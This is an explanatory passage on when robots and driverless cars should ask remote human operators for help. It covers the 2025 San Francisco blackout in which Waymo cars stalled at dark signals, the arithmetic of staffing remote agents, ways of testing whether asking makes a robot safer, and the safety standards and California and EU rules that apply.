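The driverless-vehicle companies told Senator Markey what their vehicles do when they don't get remote help. Interiano wrote that if an Aurora truck's request goes unanswered, the truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars usually ask while stationary or moving very slowly, and stay stopped if nobody can resolve the problem remotely. Waymo's cars can keep driving to find a place to pull over if they lose contact. Waymo's agents can also prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had never done this outside training. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that such plans depend on the vehicle being able to reach safety without the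 guidance it was asking for.

SAE's standard for driving automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, thinks the definition is too loose, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he argues for a minimum standard that such a state has to meet. He would classify a car as level 4, where the vehicle provides its own fallback, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a true minimal risk condition while it waits. If it simply pauses in a live lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he considers level 3 arguably more appropriate.

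The distinction mattered in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once. Gioino (2026) reported that some stood on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Whatever caused the failure, stopping on an elevated road is a poor fallback because passengers can't safely get out and walk away.

Waiting also changes whether a question is worth asking. At an 80% chance of a quiet plaza, a perfect answer was worth 4.8 to the delivery robot, or 1.8 after subtracting 3 for the operator's time. If each minute of standing at the fork subtracts another 1, the robot should ask only if it expects a reply within 1.8 minutes. If it asks two minutes before it reaches the fork, the reply can take up to 3.8 minutes. But the plaza may fill up after the operator looks at the camera and before the robot arrives, so an early answer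 is more likely to be out of date.

### Planning the question and the wait together

What the robot should ask depends on where it will be when the answer arrives, and what it should do in the meantime depends on what it has asked. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012), solve the two problems as one. Let $\psi$ be the robot's beliefs about what the operator values, $q$ a question, and $\pi$ the policy that the robot follows until the reply comes. The value of the combination in state $s$ is

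$$Q_\psi(s,q,\pi) = c(q) + r^q_\psi(s,\pi) + \sum_{s'} T^q(s' \mid s,\pi) \sum_{\psi'} H_q(\psi' \mid \psi)\, V^*_{\psi'}(s')$$

The first term is the negative reward for asking. The second is the reward the robot expects to collect while it waits. The rest is the value of its situation when the answer arrives. $T^q$ is the discounted probability that it will then be in state $s'$, $H_q$ is the probability that the answer will change its beliefs to $\psi'$, and $V^*$ is the value of acting as well as possible from there without asking again.

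For each question, the algorithm treats the arrival of the answer as the end of a short planning problem and finds the best way for the robot to act until then. It then picks the question with the highest total value. The robot's policy while waiting can depend on how long it has already waited, so it can hold off an irreversible step at first and take it later.

Cohn and colleagues tested this on an agent that assembles a machine from three components, each available in three types. Choosing a component and fitting a type are separate steps, so the job takes at least six steps, and the agent can't undo a choice. Each type is worth between 0 and 3 to the user, and the agent loses 0.2 for every step until it finishes. It asks one question at the start, about which type the user would choose for one of the components, and gets the answer two steps later.

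Over 180 trials, the agent that planned its question and its actions during the wait together did best. It asked about a component whose best type was uncertain and meanwhile fitted the ones it was surer of. The second-best agent kept to its original plan while it waited and chose the best question to go with that plan. Sometimes it couldn't benefit from the most useful answer, because it would already have fitted the part when the answer arrived. An agent that never asked came third. The agent that asked and then did nothing until it heard back did worst, because losing two steps hurt its performance more than the answer helped.

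Waiting did badly partly because a wrong part loses a few points at most in this test. If a mistake could injure somebody, doing nothing for two steps would look much better.

The calculation takes a lot of computing time because the agent had to consider 382 possible beliefs after an answer, for every state it might be in by then. Grouping similar beliefs into 20 clusters gave nearly the same results in about 30% of the time. This works because beliefs that imply similar average rewards also imply similar values. If the average rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, the values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $\varepsilon$ at the discount factor of 0.9 used here.

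The method assumes that every answer is truthful and arrives within a known maximum time, and that the delay doesn't depend on how many other robots are asking. Cohn and colleagues left the case where several robots compete for one person's attention to future work. Thirteen years later, on a winter evening, hundreds of cars competed for human attention.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and wait for a reply. According to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), its cars met the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far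 above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day outside the areas still without power.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a hearing in January, the company declined to say how many had stalled, calling the figure a trade secret. Waymo then disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. Several later accounts mistakenly reported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that some stops had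 other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The consequences included delays to emergency services as well as traffic jams. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of that hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, adds that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

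Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US highway safety regulator, argued that the problem was foreseeable because "California loses power all the time" (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo attributed the problem to a backlog, though some experts had first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' phone connections.

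Waymo describes the blackout as a "novel challenge" in which its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly. At the hearing, it took responsibility for the communication failures but denied that its agents' location played any part. Both sides have a case on timing. The suspension came less than an hour after the surge, which is fairly quick, but the cars had been detecting dark signals since noon, and each one was a warning that more questions might follow.

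Waymo has since changed the rule that produced the questions. It had introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and now thinks they no longer suit the size of its fleet. Staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there proceed "more decisively". Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. A separate alert now warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

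The change makes sense if the car mainly needs to confirm that the light is out, because news of a blackout almost settles that. But the car can't tell from that news whether a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were that evening. The value of the confirmations depends on how often an agent's reply changed what the car would have done, which Waymo doesn't report in its filing or its blog post. If replies almost never changed this, the confirmations added little safety and a lot of waiting. Otherwise, the company has reduced the risk from cars waiting but increased the risk of cars acting wrongly.

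### Why staffing for the average fails

In *Waymo's Advice, not control (2026)*, the company puts its fleet in February 2026 at 3,000 cars, with about 70 agents on duty at any time. That is one agent for every 43 cars. No company would tell Markey how often its vehicles ask for help, so the request rates below are assumptions, as is the figure of 30 seconds of an agent's time per answer. The number of agents busy at any moment is then

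$$\text{agents busy} = \frac{\text{cars} \times \text{requests per car per hour} \times 30}{3600}$$

| Requests per car per hour | Agents busy on average | Share of 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36% |
| 2 | 50 | 71% |
| 2.5 | 62.5 | 89% |
| 4 | 100 | 143% |

With 70 agents, the queue would grow without limit if each car made four requests an hour, but the agents can keep up below about 2.8. At 2.5 requests an hour, if the cars' problems are unrelated, standard queueing theory gives roughly a one-in-four chance that a car has to wait for a free agent, and an average wait of about one second. Waits are short because lulls elsewhere mostly offset random peaks in one city.

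A blackout removes this advantage. If 800 cars reach dark signals and ask for help within the same minute, 70 agents need nearly six minutes to answer them all, even if nobody else in the country needs help. Fewer than seven agents could handle the same requests spread over an hour. Waymo would need 400 agents to answer all 800 within a minute. Each car then drives on to its next dark signal, and if the cars ask again within about five minutes of moving off, the queue never clears. The waiting cars also hold up others, which may then need help too.

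Waymo told Markey that it sets staffing levels using projected mileage and records of requests by city and time of day. Such a forecast can be useless in a blackout even if it is accurate on every ordinary day. The calculation also simplifies the real fleet, in which some cars are parked, agents may handle only the types of request they are certified for, and most requests lapse because the car resolves the problem itself before anyone replies. The fleet figures are getting out of date, since Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

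Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. It is cheaper to answer a shared question once, as Waymo now does when it marks a region as blacked out. But a wrong answer would mislead every car in the region at once, so it needs more checking than a reply to a single car. This approach also requires someone to have prepared for the particular cause of the questions. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time because cars had got stuck on flooded streets in a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

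A company can also take cars off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more agents or moves work to another center. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that the state approved on 28 April 2026. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules let the department limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, and they require companies to report more about immobilized vehicles.

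### Transmission time and thinking time

Much of the public argument about remote assistance has concerned latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. The averages that companies gave Markey's office range from 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to those abroad, and Nuro's average is 200. Motional's is 300 from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

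Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A car at 30 mph covers 4 meters in 300 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to a remote driver who has to brake in time. The same delay matters little when an agent is only giving advice and the car is stopped at a traffic light that is out.

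Most of the delay comes from the operator. According to Cohn and colleagues, an operator has to finish or suspend other work, understand the robot's question, decide on an answer, and put it into words. If that takes 30 seconds, the 0.2 seconds needed to send the question abroad and return the answer is less than 1% of the total. On the evening of the blackout, the wait for a free agent was the larger problem.

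The useful figure is therefore the total time from request to reply, especially in the slowest cases. The average that Waymo gave Markey doesn't show those cases, because an average over a year could still be in seconds even if hundreds of cars had waited several minutes on one December evening.

### Which robot gets the next free operator

When more robots are waiting than there are free operators, the order in which they are answered matters. Suppose one car has pulled over and needs a 20-second answer, while another is blocking a lane and needs a one-minute answer. Each minute of waiting carries a penalty of 1 for the parked car and 20 for the blocking car. If the parked car asked first and the operator answers it first, the lane stays blocked for another 20 seconds, which adds a penalty of 6.7. If the operator answers the blocking car first, the parked car waits an extra minute, which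 adds a penalty of 1. The general rule is to divide each robot's penalty per minute by the time its answer will take and serve the robot with the highest result first.

Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He also noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. The agent then has to free the right car first, which is hard when the system handles each car separately. Waymo told the city hearing that it has since introduced a form of triage.

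Nobody can write down the cost of waiting for every situation, but a system can learn it from an operator who looks after a few robots and chooses freely which to help. With robots in place of actions, the formula for action queries gives the probability that the operator picks robot $i$ out of $n$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\varphi(s_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\varphi(s_j)}}$$

where $\varphi(s)$ is a score for how much a robot in state $s$ needs help. Once the system has estimated $\varphi$ from the operator's choices, it can score a fleet too large for anyone to watch and bring up the robot with the highest score. The comparison between robots is important. If the operator passed over a robot only because another was in worse trouble, a system that looked at each robot alone would wrongly learn that the first one needed no help. But the score still depends only on the robot's own state, so the method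 would miss a car whose only importance is that six others are stuck behind it.

Fleet-DAgger (2022), from the same team as ThriftyDAgger, also ranks robots by need, using signals such as constraint violations, uncertainty and risk of failure. It measures success by how much the whole fleet achieves per unit of human effort. This is the right measure when operators' time is scarce, but it needs a separate limit on harm, because a fleet can score well even if one neglected robot does serious damage.

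### What each question costs the other robots

Operators who have other work to do lose time whenever a robot interrupts them. Jiang and colleagues' study of the four-legged robot Spot found that fewer, better-timed alerts lowered the workload. Waymo's full-time agents, by contrast, would be idle almost two-thirds of the time at one request per car per hour, and would hardly have a pause at 2.5. Tesla says it uses software to detect inattentive operators, May Mobility keeps phones out of reach, and Waymo lets agents log out for a break and reassigns their work automatically. None of the companies gave Markey data on whether these measures reduce mistakes.

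Routine questions may also make operators less attentive. An operator who has confirmed that it is safe to cross at a hundred dark traffic signals in a row is probably less likely to notice a police officer directing traffic at the next one. If so, cutting needless confirmations would make the remaining answers more reliable as well as faster.

In a busy fleet, every question also makes other robots wait, so a robot that assigns the same penalty to every question will ask too much when the queue is longest. Raising the penalty as the queue grows reduces the number of questions, but in the plaza it can also lead the robot to take a dangerous route. At a 90% chance of quiet, a perfect answer is worth 4.4, so the robot asks when the penalty is 3. If a longer queue raises the penalty to 5, the robot takes the short route without asking, with a 10% chance of driving into a crowd. At an 80% chance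 of quiet, the same increase makes it take the long route, which is slower but harmless.

A higher penalty thus makes some robots more careful and others more reckless, depending on what each would have done without an answer. The designer can prevent the recklessness with a fixed rule that a robot must take the cautious option if it would have asked at the normal penalty but doesn't because the operators are busy. In the plaza, the cautious option is the long route. A car at a dark traffic signal may have no such route, so its designer has to decide before the blackout which intersections it may cross without help and where it can pull over at the others.

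## Testing whether asking has made the robot safer

Before a robot that asks questions can work near people, someone such as a factory manager, a hospital's safety officer or a state regulator has to approve it. The manufacturer will probably cite how often the robot completes its task and how seldom it asks for help, but neither figure measures harm. A robot can knock somebody over and still complete its task, and it can ask for help less often either because it has learned a better model or because it misses more of its own errors.

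### What to measure

The approver needs a log that records, for every decision, what the robot intended to do before it asked, what it asked, the answer, the delay and the result. The intended action is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether a question was necessary.

| Measure | How to compute it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Help rate | Questions divided by decisions | It falls when the model improves, but also when the robot overlooks its doubts |
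| Harm without asking | Harmful actions taken without asking, divided by decisions made without asking | Dividing by all decisions hides errors if the robot asks a lot |
| Needless questions | Questions where the intended action would have done just as well, divided by questions | A high share can be right if the possible harm is serious |
| Harm after a wrong answer | Harmful actions that follow wrong answers, divided by wrong answers | It has to be multiplied by the operator's error rate to give harm per question |
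| Harm while waiting | Harms between the question and the robot's next action, divided by questions | It includes harm to others, such as delaying an ambulance |
| Regret | The robot's total cost minus that of the best available asking rule on the same decisions | It depends on the penalty assigned to harm |

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* compares a robot's decisions about when to ask with a rule based only on the robot's accuracy on earlier failures of the same type. Under this rule, the robot always asks about a type of failure if its accuracy on that type is below the break-even threshold, and otherwise never asks. A robot that can tell which individual diagnoses are doubtful can beat this rule, giving it negative regret. Pathak and Krishna also consider an oracle that asks exactly when the robot is wrong. No real robot can do this, but comparing a robot with the oracle shows how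 much it could gain by recognizing its own errors better.

### How a robot that asks less can look better

In this invented example, the same robot makes 1,000 trips, with one decision per trip, under three asking rules. If it never asked, it would cause harm on 27 trips. Under the first rule, it asks on 200 trips, including 25 of those 27. Under the second, it asks on 50 of the 200, including 15 of the 27. One question in five gets no answer, and the robot then abandons the trip. Another 20 trips fail for unrelated reasons under every rule. Each question carries a penalty of 1, each unfinished trip 5 and each harm 100.

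| | Asks often | Asks seldom | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 940 | 970 | 980 |
| Help rate | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Needless questions | 175 of 200 | 35 of 50 | – |
| Harm without asking | 2 of 800 | 12 of 950 | 27 of 1,000 |
| Harm after a wrong answer | 2 of 8 | 1 of 2 | – |
| Harm while waiting | 1 | 0 | – |
| All harms | 5 | 13 | 27 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,800 |

The robot that rarely asks questions completes more trips and interrupts the operator a quarter as often, and a smaller share of its questions are needless. But it does more than twice as much harm, and its regret relative to the best of the three rules is 500.

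Most questions asked under the first rule are needless, but the rule is still worthwhile. Compared with never asking, it adds 400 in penalties for questions and lost trips and prevents 22 harms, or about 18 per harm prevented. If the penalty for each harm were below 37.5, asking rarely would have a lower total penalty than the first rule, so the approver should set the penalty for harm before seeing the results. The approver should also look at the number of harms separately.

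### Five tests

**Known faults.** The cause of a robot's failure in service is often uncertain, so a tester can deliberately put an error into the robot's model and see whether it asks before doing harm. For the yard robot, the tester would leave the model's collision estimate at 1 in 100,000 and raise the simulated risk to 1 in 1,000. Other runs could leave a variable out of the model or misstate what the operator values. The test also needs runs without a fault, because a robot that asked at every step would otherwise get a perfect score.

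Pathak and Krishna built their simulated failures this way. They required the robot to succeed in at least 95% of fault-free attempts, so they could attribute failures to the faults they introduced. They also varied how severe the faults were, for example by making objects between 1.5 and 4 times as heavy. The yard robot would fail such a test because nothing in its model would lead it to ask a question.

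**Changed surroundings.** The tester moves the robot to a new site, or changes the light, camera angle or time of day, without changing the robot's thresholds. The tester should decide beforehand how much worse the results may get. In their sensor audit, Pathak and Krishna failed any classifier that lost more than a quarter of its margin above chance. A classifier that scored 100% where chance was 40% would fail if its score dropped below 85%.

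The tester saves the state of a simulation just before the robot asks, then runs it many times with an answer and many times without. If harm follows in 2 of 100 runs with an answer and 9 of 100 without, asking in that situation prevents harm in about 7 of every 100 runs. The tester can't measure this from a recording of a real street alone, because people nearby would have reacted to any change in the robot's behavior.

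**Wrong and missing answers.** The tester scripts the operator's replies so that some are wrong, vague, late or absent. Each robot being compared should get the same replies in the same situations. Pathak and Krishna ensured this by fixing the random draws for each episode. For a driverless car, one script would have the operator answer "No" when the car asks about a school bus whose signals are on. Another would cut the connection at various moments.

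Scripting wrong answers makes testing efficient because operators rarely give them in service. Suppose an audit of 300 answers finds no errors, and the robot does no harm after any of 30 scripted wrong answers. The tester can then conclude, with 95% confidence in each case, that operators are wrong less than 1% of the time and that less than 10% of wrong answers lead to harm. The tester can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold, in which case wrong answers lead to harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions. The calculation assumes that scripted errors resemble real ones. Real operators may be wrong mostly when something blocks the camera, which is also when the robot is least able to notice the mistake.

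To test how the whole service handles many robots asking at once, the company can send its operators hundreds of simulated requests within a minute, with normal staffing and no warning. The approver should look at the longest waits and what the robots did meanwhile. The test should include calls from emergency services, which had trouble getting through to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. California has since required driverless-car companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, and a company should show that it can do so during a surge.

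### How many trials a rare harm needs

If the true chance of harm per trial is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials, or about 3,000, without any harm. A test that allows one harm needs about 4,700 trials, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The tester has to choose the design in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually approve an unsafe robot.

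Such a test also rejects many acceptable robots. A robot with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The trials have to be independent. Replaying each of 30 recorded scenes 100 times gives 3,000 runs, but if replays of the same scene nearly always end the same way, those runs provide little more evidence than 30 trials. Thirty trials without harm show only that the rate of harm is below about 10%.

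If 1 crossing in 20 falls at the end of a shift, 3,000 random crossings include about 150 of these. Even if all 150 pass without harm, they show only that the rate of harm at those times is below 2%. Staging all 3,000 crossings at the end of a shift is a better test. If all of them pass without harm, end-of-shift crossings add less than 1 in 20,000 to the overall rate of harm.

A difference in harms between two robots may be due to chance. In the invented example, the rules led to 5 and 13 harms. If these had come from separate sets of 1,000 trips, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the rules were equally safe. Testing both rules on the same trips makes the comparison more sensitive, because the harms they share can be left out. If three harms are common to both rules, 2 remain for one and 10 for the other, and chance alone would produce a split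 at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

Road testing gives little evidence about rare errors in operators' answers. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles at each testing phase for light vehicles. If a car asked one question per 100 miles and operators answered 1% of them wrongly (both figures are hypothetical), it would receive about five wrong answers in that distance.

### Protections that don't depend on asking

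A robot may never ask about an error that could cause harm, so it also needs protections that work whatever its model predicts. ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires several of these. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists an emergency stop, a protective stop that devices such as light curtains can trigger, and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, a robot that takes half a second to stop moves at most 12.5 centimetres further. Where people and robots share a space without fences, the standard also limits the force and pressure of any contact.

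The protective stop and the speed limit must meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, unless a more extensive risk assessment supports a different level. To show the same reliability for a learned asking rule by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a single robot. Engineers can establish that reliability for a simple stop circuit without such long testing because they know how its parts fail and can duplicate them.

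If asking prevents 90% of dangerous actions and a separate stop catches 99%, only 1 in 1,000 gets through, provided the two fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can make both fail.

A stop triggered by people in the robot's path could protect pedestrians in the yard even at four o'clock. It wouldn't keep the laundry robot from letting the cat out, or a car from illegally passing a school bus on a clear road. Asking the operator may be the main protection against harms that depend on permission, rules or preferences.

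These layers can also hide a poor asking rule during tests, because a protective stop prevents the harm that would have exposed it. The tester should count every time a stop intervenes after the robot has decided not to ask. These near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them also lets the tester detect differences between robots sooner.

### What standards and laws require in late 2026

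According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it wouldn't cover the hospital robot or the delivery robot on the plaza. The European Union listed the standard under its current Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows it can now presume that its robot meets the parts of the directive that the standard covers.

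The new EU Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Its text, as published by the Council of the EU (2023), contains several requirements that bear directly on asking:

- Reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. A wrong answer from an operator is surely foreseeable.
- Losing the communication link must not create a hazard.
- An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.
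- The machine must not learn new settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations.
- Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and not replace them.

The regulation also requires the machine to alert its supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. A robot with a blind spot can't do this, so an approver has good reason to insist on tests with known faults.

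Under the regulation, a remote supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. It is unclear whether an answer such as "take the forecourt" fits within those limits. A manufacturer could argue that the answer only informs the robot, which still makes the decision, but would then have to show that the robot can reject a dangerous answer.

According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. This may include a learned rule for when the robot asks its operator, if the manufacturer relies on that rule to keep people safe. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU will use a further legal act, due by 2 August 2028, to move the AI Act's main technical duties for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation.

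For driverless vehicles, UL 4600 sets out how to build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The latest edition listed is the third, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision and without expecting a person to intervene. A safety case that relies on answers from remote operators during ordinary driving does not fit well with that assumption, and the manufacturer would need separate evidence about its operators. The standard's scope statement describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

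The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), California made a safety case mandatory in April 2026, while federal safety self-assessments remain voluntary. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the safety case for a driverless vehicle must describe what triggers a request for help, what data the remote agent sees, how long responses take, and the average and maximum transmission delays. It must also describe how the company tested whether its operations can handle those delays.

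The company must explain how it sets the number of available agents, and may assign a request only to an agent certified for that type of request. Agents must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. They also need a valid driver's licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the same requirements to vehicles in commercial service.

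These provisions let a regulator ask about the right subjects, but they set no maximum waiting time for a vehicle's request or error rate for agents. Covington also notes that a permit depends on the absence of "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

California has also dropped its reports on disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over or the system switched off. Companies' reports now include collisions, system failures and "immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the vehicle or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from an agent and drives on doesn't count. Waymo reported 1,593 long stops from the blackout. Fewer than 64 of them could have been immobilizations, because in all the other cases the car drove on by itself.

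### What the companies don't disclose

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned declined to say how often their vehicles need remote help. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. That is reasonable, but a car that asks for help more often may be safer, even though it is less autonomous.

Without knowing the number of requests, outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the known errors. The wrong answer in Austin could be one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has enough agents on duty. If its cars stop in traffic less often than they used to, outsiders can't tell whether the cars drive better or the threshold for asking has been raised.

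Publishing the help rate alone could do harm, because companies would compete to lower it, and the easiest way to do that is to let cars act on weaker evidence. A useful disclosure would give the requests per mile for each type of question, the audited error rate of the answers, the longest waits, and the number of harms and near misses when the car asked a question and when it didn't. Companies probably have most of these figures, since several already audit their agents' sessions.

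The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released the findings in March and announced that the senator had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and was preparing a bill to set standards for delays, agents' qualifications and reporting. Meanwhile, anyone asked to approve a fleet can make these figures a condition of approval.
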